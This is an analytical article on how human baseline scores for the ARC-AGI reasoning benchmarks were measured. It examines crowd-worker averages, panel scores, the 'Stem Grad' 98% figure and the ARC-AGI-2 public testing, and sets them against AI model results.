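# Human baselines on ARC-AGI: how average people, graduates and panels compare with AI systems

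## The puzzles, the scoring and the human scores on record

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of three puzzle benchmarks for comparing the reasoning of AI systems and people. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, released the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the series, runs competitions on it and publishes the scores of commercial AI models. The puzzles require no language or specialised knowledge. ARC Prize presents them as easy for people, but published human scores range from about 50% to 100%, depending on who took the test, how many tries they had and how the testers combined the results.

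### A puzzle in four cells

In each task from the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the input grid of each pair into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule from these examples and build the output for a new input grid.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a miniature task with two-by-two grids. In the grids below, each number stands for a colour, 0 marks the background, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

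| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the whole grid with the colour of the one coloured cell, so the answer is four 8s. The colour 8 doesn't appear in the examples, and no example input has its coloured cell in the bottom right corner, so a test-taker could not get the answer by memorising the examples.

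Real tasks are larger, with ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, includes tasks that require completing a symmetrical pattern, finding the most common shape, and extending a diagonal line until it rebounds off a red obstacle.

The test-taker chooses the height, width and colours of the output grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Some tasks have two or more test pairs, each made up of a test input and its correct output. Under the rule in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the repository that holds the puzzle files, a test-taker solves such a task only by getting every output right. The score therefore depends on whether one counts tasks or test pairs. The final score in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* is an average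 over test outputs, so an entry that gets one of two right receives partial credit, while under the repository's rule it would receive none. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that 32% of the candidate tasks they tried out on people had more than one test pair.

People and machines both get more than one try. Chollet at first allowed three per test input, because a task may be slightly ambiguous and a test-taker may slip while filling in the grid. The limit was two by the 2024 competition, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) describe in *ARC Prize 2024*, and it has stayed at two for both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Under this rule, which researchers write as pass@2, a test-taker gets credit if either answer is right. ARC Prize (2025), in the post that launched ARC-AGI-2, gives similar reasons for the second attempt. Some tasks take two guesses to disambiguate,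 and the extra guess also allows for mistakes in the dataset. A person will tend to score higher with three tries than with two, so a human score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

### Three versions and their hidden sets

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
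| Kind of puzzle | grid tasks | harder grid tasks, often with several interacting rules | interactive games without instructions |
| Public training or demonstration set | 400 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | 120 | none |
| Semi-private evaluation set | 100 (since mid-2024) | 120 | 55 |
| Private evaluation set | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| What the score counts | correct answers, two attempts per test input | correct answers, two attempts per test input | actions, relative to a human count |

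Anyone can download the public sets, so a model may have been trained on those puzzles. ARC Prize therefore tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which only a few outside parties, such as the companies that run the models, can see. It keeps the private set for competition entries, which run without internet access.

Scores on different evaluation sets are not always comparable. The public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 has generally proved easier than the private one, according to Chollet and colleagues. For ARC-AGI-2, they sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the three evaluation sets. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made its public games easier than the hidden ones.

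People also take longer on ARC-AGI-2 tasks than on ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives averages of about 30 seconds per task for the first version and about 300 seconds for the second. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives a lower figure for the second version, 2.7 minutes (162 seconds), which is still several times the ARC-AGI-1 average.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with games, which ARC Prize calls environments, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to discover the rules by trying things out. Each environment has several levels, and the first is deliberately easy. Players don't submit answer grids, so the two-attempt rule doesn't apply. An AI's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many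 actions it takes compared with a median human player.

### What Chollet set out to measure

Chollet built the benchmark around a definition that separates intelligence from skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system knew at the outset (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how hard it is to get from that practice to the new problems (generalisation difficulty). If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise for the same time on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to be highly skilled.

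Much of the task format follows from this definition. Each task gives only a handful of examples, which keeps experience small and roughly equal. Each also has its own rule, so that nobody can prepare for it. Chollet did not expect practice on the training set to raise people's scores, but he acknowledged that this would need to be checked. The priors are ones that children typically acquire before the age of four: a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

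Chollet argues that a fair comparison between a machine and a person requires a shared range of tasks, similar priors, and a fixed level of skill that both can reach. The more intelligent of the two is the one that reaches that level with less experience. In his view, comparing the highest skill each attains does not compare their intelligence.

The scores on the first two versions are cruder than that. They record the share of puzzles solved, and reflect efficiency only in that each puzzle gives few examples. *On the Measure of Intelligence* also has a mathematical version of the definition, which measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But Chollet conceded that the benchmark did not quantify the generalisation difficulty of its own tasks. He planned to estimate it by giving the tasks to many people, so human scores were meant from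 the start to help measure the tasks as well as to provide a baseline for AI systems.

### "Easy for humans, hard for AI"

ARC Prize's design principle is "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Its *ARC-AGI Series* treats the human mind as the natural reference point for judging machines because it is the only existing proof of general intelligence. The March 2025 launch post defines the arrival of artificial general intelligence as the point when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

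On that definition, the argument depends on human scores as much as on AI scores. If an AI system fails a puzzle that most people also fail, its failure is not evidence of a gap between AI and humans. "Easy for humans" can mean that nearly everyone solves a puzzle, or only that at least one person does.

For years, there was little evidence of how well people do on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a typical person can solve most of the evaluation set without training, but gave no percentage. The strongest support was that at least one of three high-IQ people, working separately, had solved each task. Two people tried the private set and scored 97% and 98%. University researchers later gave the public tasks to paid online workers, but ARC Prize had no human baseline of its own for the hidden tasks, a gap that Chollet and colleagues list among the limitations of ARC-AGI-1.

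The "hard for AI" half has changed much faster. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported competition scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 for a system that runs an open-source model offline on limited hardware. Once AI scores on the grid tasks reach 60% or more, whether a system is above or below "human level" depends on the choice of human baseline.

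### Two human rows in one table

The score table in the March 2025 launch post has two rows for people. They appear here with the row for the table's strongest AI system, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Row in the launch table | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, "at least 2 humans" | 98% | 100% | $17 |
| People, "average" | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
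| Early o3 (o3-preview-low) | 75.7% | 4% (provisional) | $200 |

The table's two human scores are 34 points apart on ARC-AGI-1 and 40 points apart on ARC-AGI-2. The higher score rises slightly from the old version to the new, while the lower one falls slightly. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview scored above the lower human score and well below the higher one. That comparison is rough because the AI result comes from the semi-private set, while the human scores come from the public set, according to the table's footnote.

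Both rows can be right. If three people try three puzzles and each fails a different one, each person solves two out of three, so the average is 67%. But each puzzle has two solvers, so the group scores 100% on an "at least 2 humans" count, even though nobody in it solved all three.

A human baseline on these puzzles can measure how well a typical person does, how well a strong person does, whether anyone in a group can solve a given puzzle, or how efficiently people solve the puzzles.

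An average score is the share of attempted puzzles that typical participants solve. The lower row gives two such scores, 64.2% for crowd workers and 60% for members of the public whom ARC Prize tested in person. A single benchmark can have more than one average, and the ARC Prize repository lists 66% for the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

Measuring what a strong person can do requires one individual to work through a whole set, as each of the two testers of the private ARC-AGI-1 set did. No row of the launch table is labeled as an individual's score of this kind. The 98% in the upper row matches the better tester's score, so it may describe one capable person rather than a panel.

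A panel score is the share of puzzles solved by at least one member of a group, or in some cases at least two. It is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, and because different members can solve different puzzles, it can be higher than any member's own score. The two private-set testers scored 97% and 98% individually, but together they solved all 100 tasks. *ARC Prize 2024*, by Chollet and colleagues, reports that 99% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of the ten crowd workers assigned to each. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is also a panel score, from a test in which, by ARC Prize's count, about nine or ten people tried each task.

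Efficiency was first measured in dollars per task. The launch table's figure of $17 reflects an attendance fee of $115 to $150 plus $5 for each solved task, and ARC Prize thinks people could do the work for $2 to $5. ARC-AGI-3 instead measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs the first time they play a game. ARC Prize initially used the second-best player on each level as the standard, then switched to the median player in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026.

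## The average online worker on ARC-AGI-1

*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), the first published study of ordinary people solving ARC-AGI-1 tasks, appeared more than a year after the benchmark's release. A single highly skilled person had designed all the tasks, and the winning program in a 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, had solved only 21% of the hidden ones. The researchers wanted to find out whether the average person could do better.

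The researchers, at New York University, recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Each participant got 10 tasks, drawn at random from a pool of 40, and had three attempts at each. After each attempt, they learned whether it was right. They earned $7.50, with a possible $1 bonus, for a session that took 41 minutes on average.

On the average task, 83.8% of the people who tried it succeeded, and the most common individual score was 10 out of 10. Only 38.1% of people solved the hardest task, and tasks that involved logic, rotations or flips tended to be harder than tasks about changing colours.

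These 40 tasks were relatively easy. They all came from the training set, and the researchers excluded tasks with more than one test input or an output grid larger than 15 by 15 cells. As a rough indication of the difference in difficulty, the Kaggle winner solved 57.5% of the 40 tasks, nearly three times its score on the hidden set. People would probably do worse on the hidden tasks too, but not necessarily by as much, because difficulty for people only partly matched difficulty for the program (the rank correlation was 0.35).

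### The 85% prize threshold

The 2024 ARC Prize competition set a target of 85%, close to the 83.8% figure. It offered $600,000 to the first team to reach that score on the private evaluation set, as Chollet and colleagues describe in *ARC Prize 2024*. At launch, the organisers presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set.

They withdrew that description about a day later. In an update on the launch, ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged that researchers had tested people only on the public training set, which is easier. The organisers had considered a target as high as 95% to 100%, and they called their final choice of 85% "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because of the existing research and because it seemed high enough to count as solving the benchmark but low enough to allow for flaws in it.

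ARC Prize didn't name the research it had in mind, but it was most likely the NYU study. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, linked the threshold to that study's result in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), though she wasn't sure why the organisers had picked 85%. She also warned that the human figure was probably too high for the evaluation sets. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly noted in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that the 85% MTurk baseline was for training tasks and that there was no such baseline for the harder public test tasks.

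The threshold therefore rests partly on the NYU study, but nobody had measured a human average of 85% on the tasks the prize applied to. Treating it as a human baseline could make AI systems look further behind than they were. Greenblatt's own system, which had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of programs per task, scored 71% on a sample of training tasks and 50% on a sample of public evaluation tasks, according to Mitchell. These scores are 13 and 34 points below the human score of 84%, but the human score came from training tasks, so only the first comparison uses the same task set.

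ARC Prize kept the 85% target when it moved the competition to the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025.

### An easier variant, and stricter rules about who counts

People score higher still on ConceptARC, a separate set of puzzles in the same format. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023) thought that many of Chollet's tasks were difficult even for people, and that such a hard benchmark might hide real progress by machines. They wrote simpler tasks around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test inputs per task. Human accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% depending on the concept. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports overall human accuracy of 91%.

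Participants again had three attempts. Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people through MTurk and a similar website, Prolific, but excluded 67 of them. Of those, 55 had written empty or meaningless explanations of their solutions, such as "Nice", and the other 12 had failed at least two extremely simple tasks included as attention checks. The researchers considered this screening crucial because pretending to fail a puzzle was always quicker than trying to solve it.

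The 91% comes from people who had shown some effort, on puzzles the researchers designed to be easy, so it isn't an estimate of how people do on ARC-AGI-1. It does suggest that a crowd-worker average depends on how researchers handle participants who don't try.

### All 800 public tasks

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 40-task estimate with data on every public task in ARC-AGI-1. The team was again at NYU and included three of the four researchers from the 2021 study. They tested 1,729 MTurk workers, 783 on the training set and 946 on the public evaluation set.

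Each worker got five tasks chosen at random from one of the two sets, except the first 241 people on the training set, who got ten. The researchers then halved the number so that fewer people would drop out. About 12 people tried each training task and about 10 tried each evaluation task.

Each worker first solved a practice puzzle and passed a short quiz on the rules. The five tasks had no individual time limits. The worker had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was right, but not where the mistake was. After the first attempt, and before hearing the result, the worker had to describe the rule in words. Everyone who finished earned $10. The researchers picked one of the worker's tasks at random and added $1 if the worker had solved it and described its rule adequately.

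The researchers used only the first test input of each task, which is more lenient than ARC Prize's rule for whole tasks. This can't have raised the averages much, because fewer than 20 tasks in each set have more than one test input.

LeGris and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved each task, then averaged those shares across the set. The ranges in the table show how far missing results could move each average.

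| Attempts allowed | Public evaluation set | Range | Training set | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 41.6–54.6% | 59.9% | 57.6–61.5% |
| Two | 60.2% | 52.4–65.4% | 72.6% | 69.7–73.7% |
| Three | 64.2% | 55.9–68.9% | 76.2% | 73.3–77.2% |

On the training set, the three-attempt average is 7.6 points below the 83.8% from 2021. Task success rates in the full training set have a standard deviation of 21.5 points, so the average of 40 random tasks has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The gap is more than twice that, so chance in which 40 tasks were drawn could explain some of it but probably not all. Leaving out large output grids may also have raised the 2021 average, since training tasks with larger outputs were slightly harder for people.

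With three attempts, workers scored 12 points lower on the evaluation set than on the training set. A lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap, because workers on both sets came from the same website for the same basic pay, and those on the evaluation set spent more time per attempt. Bigger grids alone don't explain it either. The average evaluation output has 235 cells, compared with 136 in the training set, but within the evaluation set, grid size had almost no relationship with success. LeGris and colleagues suspect that the rules are harder to work out or carry out. For example, people tended to have difficulty with tasks that require laying one part of a grid over another and applying a logical operation.

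The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Scientific Data* in August 2025 as *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. The preprint's title called the work a "robust estimate of human performance", but the journal version's title and abstract describe it as a collection of answers, mouse-click records and written explanations. The abstract also no longer includes the averages.

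### The people who left early

Of the 946 people given tasks from the evaluation set, 242 left before completing all their tasks. Five tasks each should have produced 4,730 results, but 13.3% (about 630) were missing. The published average excludes the missing results.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers randomly drew extra tasks for each person who had completed fewer than five, bringing their total to five. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with all the added tasks counted as failures and 1,000 times with them all counted as successes.

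A rough calculation nearly matches the simulations, which gave 55.9% and 68.9%. People solved 64.2% of about 4,100 recorded tasks, or roughly 2,630. Counting the 630 missing results as failures gives 2,630 out of 4,730, or about 56%, and counting them as successes gives 3,260 out of 4,730, or about 69%.

LeGris and colleagues considered both bounds somewhat unrealistic. People may leave because they run out of time, hit a technical problem or lose interest, so there is no reason to assume that they would have either failed or solved every remaining task. The dropouts could not have moved the true figure outside these bounds, and it probably lies well inside them.

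The average online worker's true score may be below 64.2%. About 26% of people on the evaluation set failed to finish, compared with 11% on the easier training set, even though some of the training group had twice as many tasks to do. Some people may have quit because the puzzles were difficult. If so, they would probably have scored lower than those who stayed. Most of those who quit gave no reason, so the data can't confirm this.

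The range also leaves out uncertainty about whether MTurk workers resemble the general population and whether they would have scored higher for better pay.

### Three attempts for people, two for AI

ARC Prize's March 2025 launch table lists the average human score on ARC-AGI-1 as 64.2%, which is the score with three attempts. ARC Prize stated in a note under the table that all its scores were pass@2 (two attempts). That is true of the AI scores, but the average human score with two attempts is 60.2%.

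The four-point difference removes almost all of the gap between the table's human averages for the two versions, since the ARC-AGI-2 average is 60%. Even then, the averages can't show that the two versions are equally hard, because the people, setting and pay differed.

The table's cost of $17 per task comes from the ARC-AGI-2 test sessions and doesn't apply to the MTurk workers, who received $2 per task before any bonus.

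Extra attempts raised people's scores more than those of the AI systems in the same study. A second attempt raised the human average on the evaluation set from 47.8% to 60.2%. Greenblatt's system went from 38.5% to 42.0%, and a simpler system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 19.3% to 20.7%. One possible reason is that people knew their first answer was wrong before they tried again. Compared with scoring under the two-attempt rule, using one-attempt scores would make people look worse relative to these systems, and using human scores after three attempts makes people look better.

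The choice between the training and evaluation sets affects scores more than the third attempt does, but it's easy to overlook when quoting the numbers. *EasyARC* (2025), which introduced another set of visual puzzles, gave average human performance on ARC as between 73.3% and 77.2%. That is the range for the training set with three attempts. The corresponding range for the evaluation set is 55.9% to 68.9%.

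Chollet gave a similarly high estimate around the time OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, writing on X that an average person off the street would score 70% to 80%. This agrees with the study's training-set averages for two and three attempts. It is too high for MTurk workers on the harder public evaluation set, who would have averaged 68.9% with three attempts even if every missing result had been a success. Chollet may have been thinking of a different group of people.

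### Seconds or minutes

How easy a puzzle is for people also depends on how long it takes them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page describes the tasks as "trivial for humans". Chollet and colleagues wrote in their ARC-AGI-2 paper that people could often solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks "almost instantaneously", which fits ARC Prize's average of about 30 seconds.

The MTurk workers took much longer, averaging 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the training set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation set. LeGris and colleagues measured the time from when a worker first saw a task to when they submitted their last answer, then divided it by the number of attempts.

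These averages may somewhat overstate how long a typical puzzle takes. On the evaluation set, people completed the whole experiment in 28 minutes 51 seconds on average, or less than six minutes per task, including all attempts. That is still more than ten times ARC Prize's figure.

Workers spend much of their time building the answer. A worker might see the rule quickly and then spend minutes setting the grid's size and colouring its cells. To estimate thinking time separately, the researchers added up pauses of at least five seconds between actions, leaving out time spent writing and counting only tasks that people eventually solved. By this measure, people spent an average of 1 minute 6 seconds thinking per attempt on the training set and 1 minute 37 seconds on the evaluation set. Thinking alone took two to three times as long as the 30 seconds that ARC Prize gives for an entire task.

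The closest match for 30 seconds comes from the 2021 study, in which Johnson and colleagues found that people waited 36 seconds on average before their first action and needed 3 minutes 6 seconds for the whole task. These figures are for the 40 easier tasks, and people may have made their first click before they understood the rule.

The MTurk workers spent longer on an attempt at an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle than the 2.7-minute average for ARC-AGI-2, although ARC Prize claims that people need far longer on ARC-AGI-2. Differences in the people, the software and the need to write explanations could explain this. A fair comparison would time the same people on both versions with the same software.

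### What workers do and what people can do

LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance, which is how well a certain group does under certain conditions, from competence, which is whether people can solve the puzzles at all. They caution that 64.2% measures the performance of MTurk workers at the pay offered, and that it might change with a broader sample, more time pressure or pay that depended on correct answers.

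The pay in this study gave workers little reason to struggle with a hard puzzle. The bonus depended on one task out of five, so solving one more task raised the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, worth an average of 20 cents for a $1 bonus. Someone who submitted three careless answers and moved on still received the $10. Judging by the minutes they spent, many people tried anyway, but a failure could mean that the worker didn't understand the puzzle, made a slip or had stopped caring.

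The average is a reasonable baseline for comparing an AI system with a worker hired online for a few dollars, because an employer would also get the careless mistakes and lost interest that lower the human score. Those lapses distort the result if the question is whether the system can reason about something that people cannot, because a worker who scored lower may have been bored rather than unable to see the rule.

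The researchers measured competence with a panel score, which counts a task as solved if at least one person solved it. The panel score was 98.8% on the 800 tasks. They expected this kind of measure to last longer than the average because it depends less on pay and motivation. The average did soon lose its value as a target. In their preprint, the researchers took people's lead over the AI systems of the day as a sign of a substantial gap in intelligence. By December 2024, an early version of o3 had scored 82.8% on the same public evaluation set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

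No participant saw more than ten of the 800 tasks, so neither measure gives the score of one capable person who takes the whole test and tries hard throughout.

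## The score credited to STEM graduates

ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed a "Stem Grad", a graduate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, at 98% on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $10 per task. It has also listed the average MTurk worker at 77% and $3 per task. These scores suggest that a technical degree adds about 21 points.

The 77% and 98% scores aren't comparable because they appear to come from different sets of tasks. The 77% is close to the average that LeGris and colleagues found on the easier training set. They found an average of 64.2% on the public evaluation set. The 98% appears to come from one person's attempt at the private evaluation set, and ARC Prize has published almost nothing about that person.

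### Two testers and three labels

Two people worked through the 100 private tasks, and the better one scored 98%. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet and colleagues report in a single sentence the two scores and that the pair together solved every task. The ARC-AGI-2 paper, also by Chollet and colleagues, calls this "initial testing by two individuals" and adds no detail about who they were.

Neither account mentions a degree. Chollet and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the testers, how long the testers took, how many attempts they had or whether they had seen ARC tasks before. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, so the testers may have had one more than AI systems get today. In December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that it had paid people roughly $5 per task to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, but did not say whether these two testers were among them.

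The 98% figure also appears under the label "Human Panel", in the "at least 2 humans" row of the March 2025 launch table. ARC Prize linked that row to the public evaluation set, but the two testers took the private one, so the figure may have a different origin. LeGris and colleagues found that 97.8% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one MTurk worker within two attempts, which rounds to 98%. That matches the table's footnote, but the row's label requires two solvers per task.

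A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 Human Baseline Surpassed*, treats the "Human Panel" figure as the score of the better private-set tester. This is the more natural reading for the "Stem Grad" row, at least, because the label refers to a graduate, not a pool of online workers. The post also assumes that the two testers were not chosen at random.

### One precise score, no group average

A score of 98 out of 100 is a fairly precise measure of one person's performance. If the private tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% Wilson interval (a margin of error suited to percentages near 0 or 100) is about 93% to 99.4% for this tester and about 91.5% to 99% for the other, who scored 97%. These intervals overlap so much that the one-point difference is not good evidence that one tester is better.

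These intervals account for chance differences in which tasks the testers got, but not in which people took the test, and more tasks would not reduce that second uncertainty. If only half of STEM graduates could score 97% or more, two picked at random would both do so a quarter of the time. If only a quarter could, both would still do so about 6% of the time. Two high scores would therefore be weak evidence about a typical graduate, even from a random sample.

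Nothing indicates that the testers were a random sample of STEM graduates. ARC Prize cites the test as confirmation that people can solve the tasks, and anyone checking that has good reason to choose people who are likely to succeed. Without knowing how the testers were selected, readers can't calculate a meaningful confidence interval for graduates as a group.

In the ARC-AGI-2 paper, Chollet and colleagues describe strong performers by ability rather than education. They report that highly intelligent people found ARC-AGI-1 easy and could solve more than 97% of its tasks. They list this as a flaw because a test can't distinguish between strong performers if they all score nearly full marks. The baseline is also slightly circular, since people who are very good at reasoning can be expected to do very well on reasoning puzzles.

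### How much individuals differ

MTurk workers differed widely in how well they did, which the average score doesn't show. If every worker had the same 64.2% chance of solving each evaluation task, about 11% would solve all five (0.642⁵) and about 0.6% would solve none (0.358⁵). LeGris and colleagues found that 33.8% of workers solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none.

The large differences in difficulty between tasks don't explain the pattern, because each worker got a random draw of tasks. Equally able workers would all still have a 64.2% chance of success on each draw.

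Dropouts explain part of the spread in scores, because someone who left after one task must have solved either everything or nothing. The 242 people who left early had completed about 580 tasks, an average of 2.4 each. The number of perfect records would be highest if they had all left after either one task or four, but even then equally able workers would have had perfect records only about 19% of the time. About 5% would have solved nothing, or up to 11% if that group includes people who left before completing any task. The remaining spread must reflect differences between workers, which could be in effort as well as ability.

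A later experiment measured individuals more directly by giving each person many more tasks. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, selected 75 tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, excluding any whose output grid differs in size from the input. They allowed people up to two hours and three attempts per task.

The 220 MTurk workers in the analysis completed 58 tasks on average. Individual scores ranged from 13.7% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. If all the workers had been equally able, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 points. The true range was probably wider, because the researchers excluded 13 people who solved ten tasks or fewer.

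At least one of these workers solved every task they completed. The tasks were easier than the private set, but this shows that someone hired online can get a near-perfect score.

Over the two-hour session, the MTurk workers in the experiment started their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly, so practice didn't make them better at finding the rules. Knowing the format might still have helped the private-set testers if they had spent months designing or studying such puzzles.

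### Students, graduates and everyone else

Ahn and colleagues also gave the same 75 tasks to 40 people recruited through a university's student job board. This is the closest available comparison between people at a university and a broader group.

| | Student job board | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 40 | 220 |
| Supervision | experimenter on a video call | none |
| Pay | $30 | $5, plus 10 to 20 cents per solved task |
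| Examples and answer grid | side by side | on separate screens |
| Average score, three attempts | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| Standard deviation of scores | 10.2 points | 16.6 points |
| First-attempt success on the median task | 69.4% | 73.9% |

The job-board group scored nine points higher, a gap that chance alone would be unlikely to produce in groups of this size. But its members were also paid more, used a more convenient screen and had a researcher watching them. Any of these differences could have raised their scores.

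On first attempts, the MTurk workers did slightly better on the median task. That would fit with the job-board group being more willing to retry after a wrong answer, rather than quicker to see the rule. But the comparison is imperfect because the researchers removed the weakest scorers only from the MTurk group.

The experiment also did not compare graduates with non-graduates. Ahn and colleagues collected no demographic information from the job-board group, and 134 of the 220 MTurk workers (61%) reported a bachelor's degree or higher.

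The researchers didn't report scores by degree, but their totals limit how well the graduates can have done. The median MTurk score was 83.6%, so about 110 people scored at or below it. Only 86 people lacked a bachelor's degree, so at least 24 of those 110 were graduates. At least 18% of the graduates therefore scored 83.6% or less, on training tasks and with three attempts.

These graduates could have degrees in any subject, and some may not have tried very hard. Still, a degree did not guarantee a score in the high nineties.

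Undergraduates also fell well short of 98% on a different set of ARC-like puzzles. In *ARCANA* (2026), 80 participants from an undergraduate sample averaged between 58% and 69%, depending on the set of tasks. They had one attempt, and it often helped to recognise a real-world idea behind a puzzle, such as Kepler's second law. These averages can't substitute for scores on ARC-AGI-1, but they make it harder to assume that university students as a group find such puzzles trivial.

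### What ARC Prize found about background

ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public on candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 and looked for a link between their background and performance. Before starting, participants completed a survey that, according to Chollet and colleagues, covered their demographics, problem-solving habits and cognitive state at the time.

Performance varied considerably between participants, and those who worked faster also tended to be more accurate. But none of the survey answers had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. Chollet and colleagues checked factors including occupation, industry, technical experience, programming proficiency, mathematical background and aptitude for solving puzzles. They don't name degree level, though it may be one of the "various other measured attributes" they mention.

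They take this as evidence that the tasks test general problem-solving rather than knowledge from a particular profession or education. If they are right, the "Stem Grad" label links the 98% score to a background that made no clear difference in ARC Prize's own testing, at least on the newer version.

The result probably rules out a very large advantage for people with technical backgrounds. If a quarter of the participants were strong in mathematics and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. An advantage of 20 points would be obvious, but one of three or four points could easily go undetected. Chollet and colleagues don't give the size of any of the relationships they tested, so readers can't tell how close to zero they were.

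Noisy measurements could also have hidden a modest effect. Participants attempted an average of 33 test pairs each, few enough for luck to move a typical person's score by about 8 points. The survey also relied on people's own descriptions of their skills. People who are good at puzzles would presumably do better on a puzzle test, but participants' answers about puzzle-solving didn't predict their scores, so their answers about mathematics may not have been very informative either.

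The participants had also chosen to spend 90 minutes solving puzzles on a computer. People who dislike such puzzles were probably less likely to sign up, whatever their education. Accountants and programmers who volunteer for a puzzle study may therefore be more alike than accountants and programmers in general. If so, education could matter more in the general population than it did in this sample.

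The evidence therefore doesn't rule out that STEM graduates do better than other people, but it gives little support to a gap of 20 points or more. None of it comes from a study that recruited both groups and tested them under the same conditions.

### Chollet's "smart human"

In ARC Prize's December 2024 post announcing o3's results, Chollet also predicted that "a smart human" would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with no training, while o3 might score under 30%. The post included no human data to support the 95% figure and didn't define "smart".

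ARC Prize later reported that members of the public scored about 60% on average. This doesn't refute the prediction, since a few people could score far above the average, but it does mean that anyone scoring 95% would be exceptional compared with the people ARC Prize tested.

The 90-minute sessions were too short to show how any one participant would score on a full 120-task evaluation set. A typical participant got through only a fraction of that many tasks, and many of the puzzles they saw were left out of the final benchmark. At the participants' median pace of 2.3 minutes per test pair, a full set would take one person at least four and a half hours. Paying a few dozen graduates and non-graduates to each spend a day on the same set would provide the strong-individual baseline that ARC-AGI-2 lacks.

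## The average member of the public on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize paid 407 members of the public to try candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 and used the results to decide which tasks to keep. Estimates of the average participant's score range from about 53% to 75%. Most of this spread comes from differences in how the results were counted, since with this many participants, chance differences in who took part would probably move the average by only about one percentage point.

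### Ninety minutes in a conference room

Chollet and colleagues held the tests between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly at a venue in San Diego. Up to 34 people at a time worked individually at computers in a conference room. After a short survey and a tutorial on the software, they spent the rest of the 90-minute session on randomly assigned tasks. They received $115 to $150 for coming and $5 for each task they solved. ARC Prize reported at the launch that 30% of the people who registered didn't show up.

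The 407 people took part in 515 sessions, so 108 sessions were return visits by people who already knew the format. Knowing the format may not have helped them much, because every task has its own rule.

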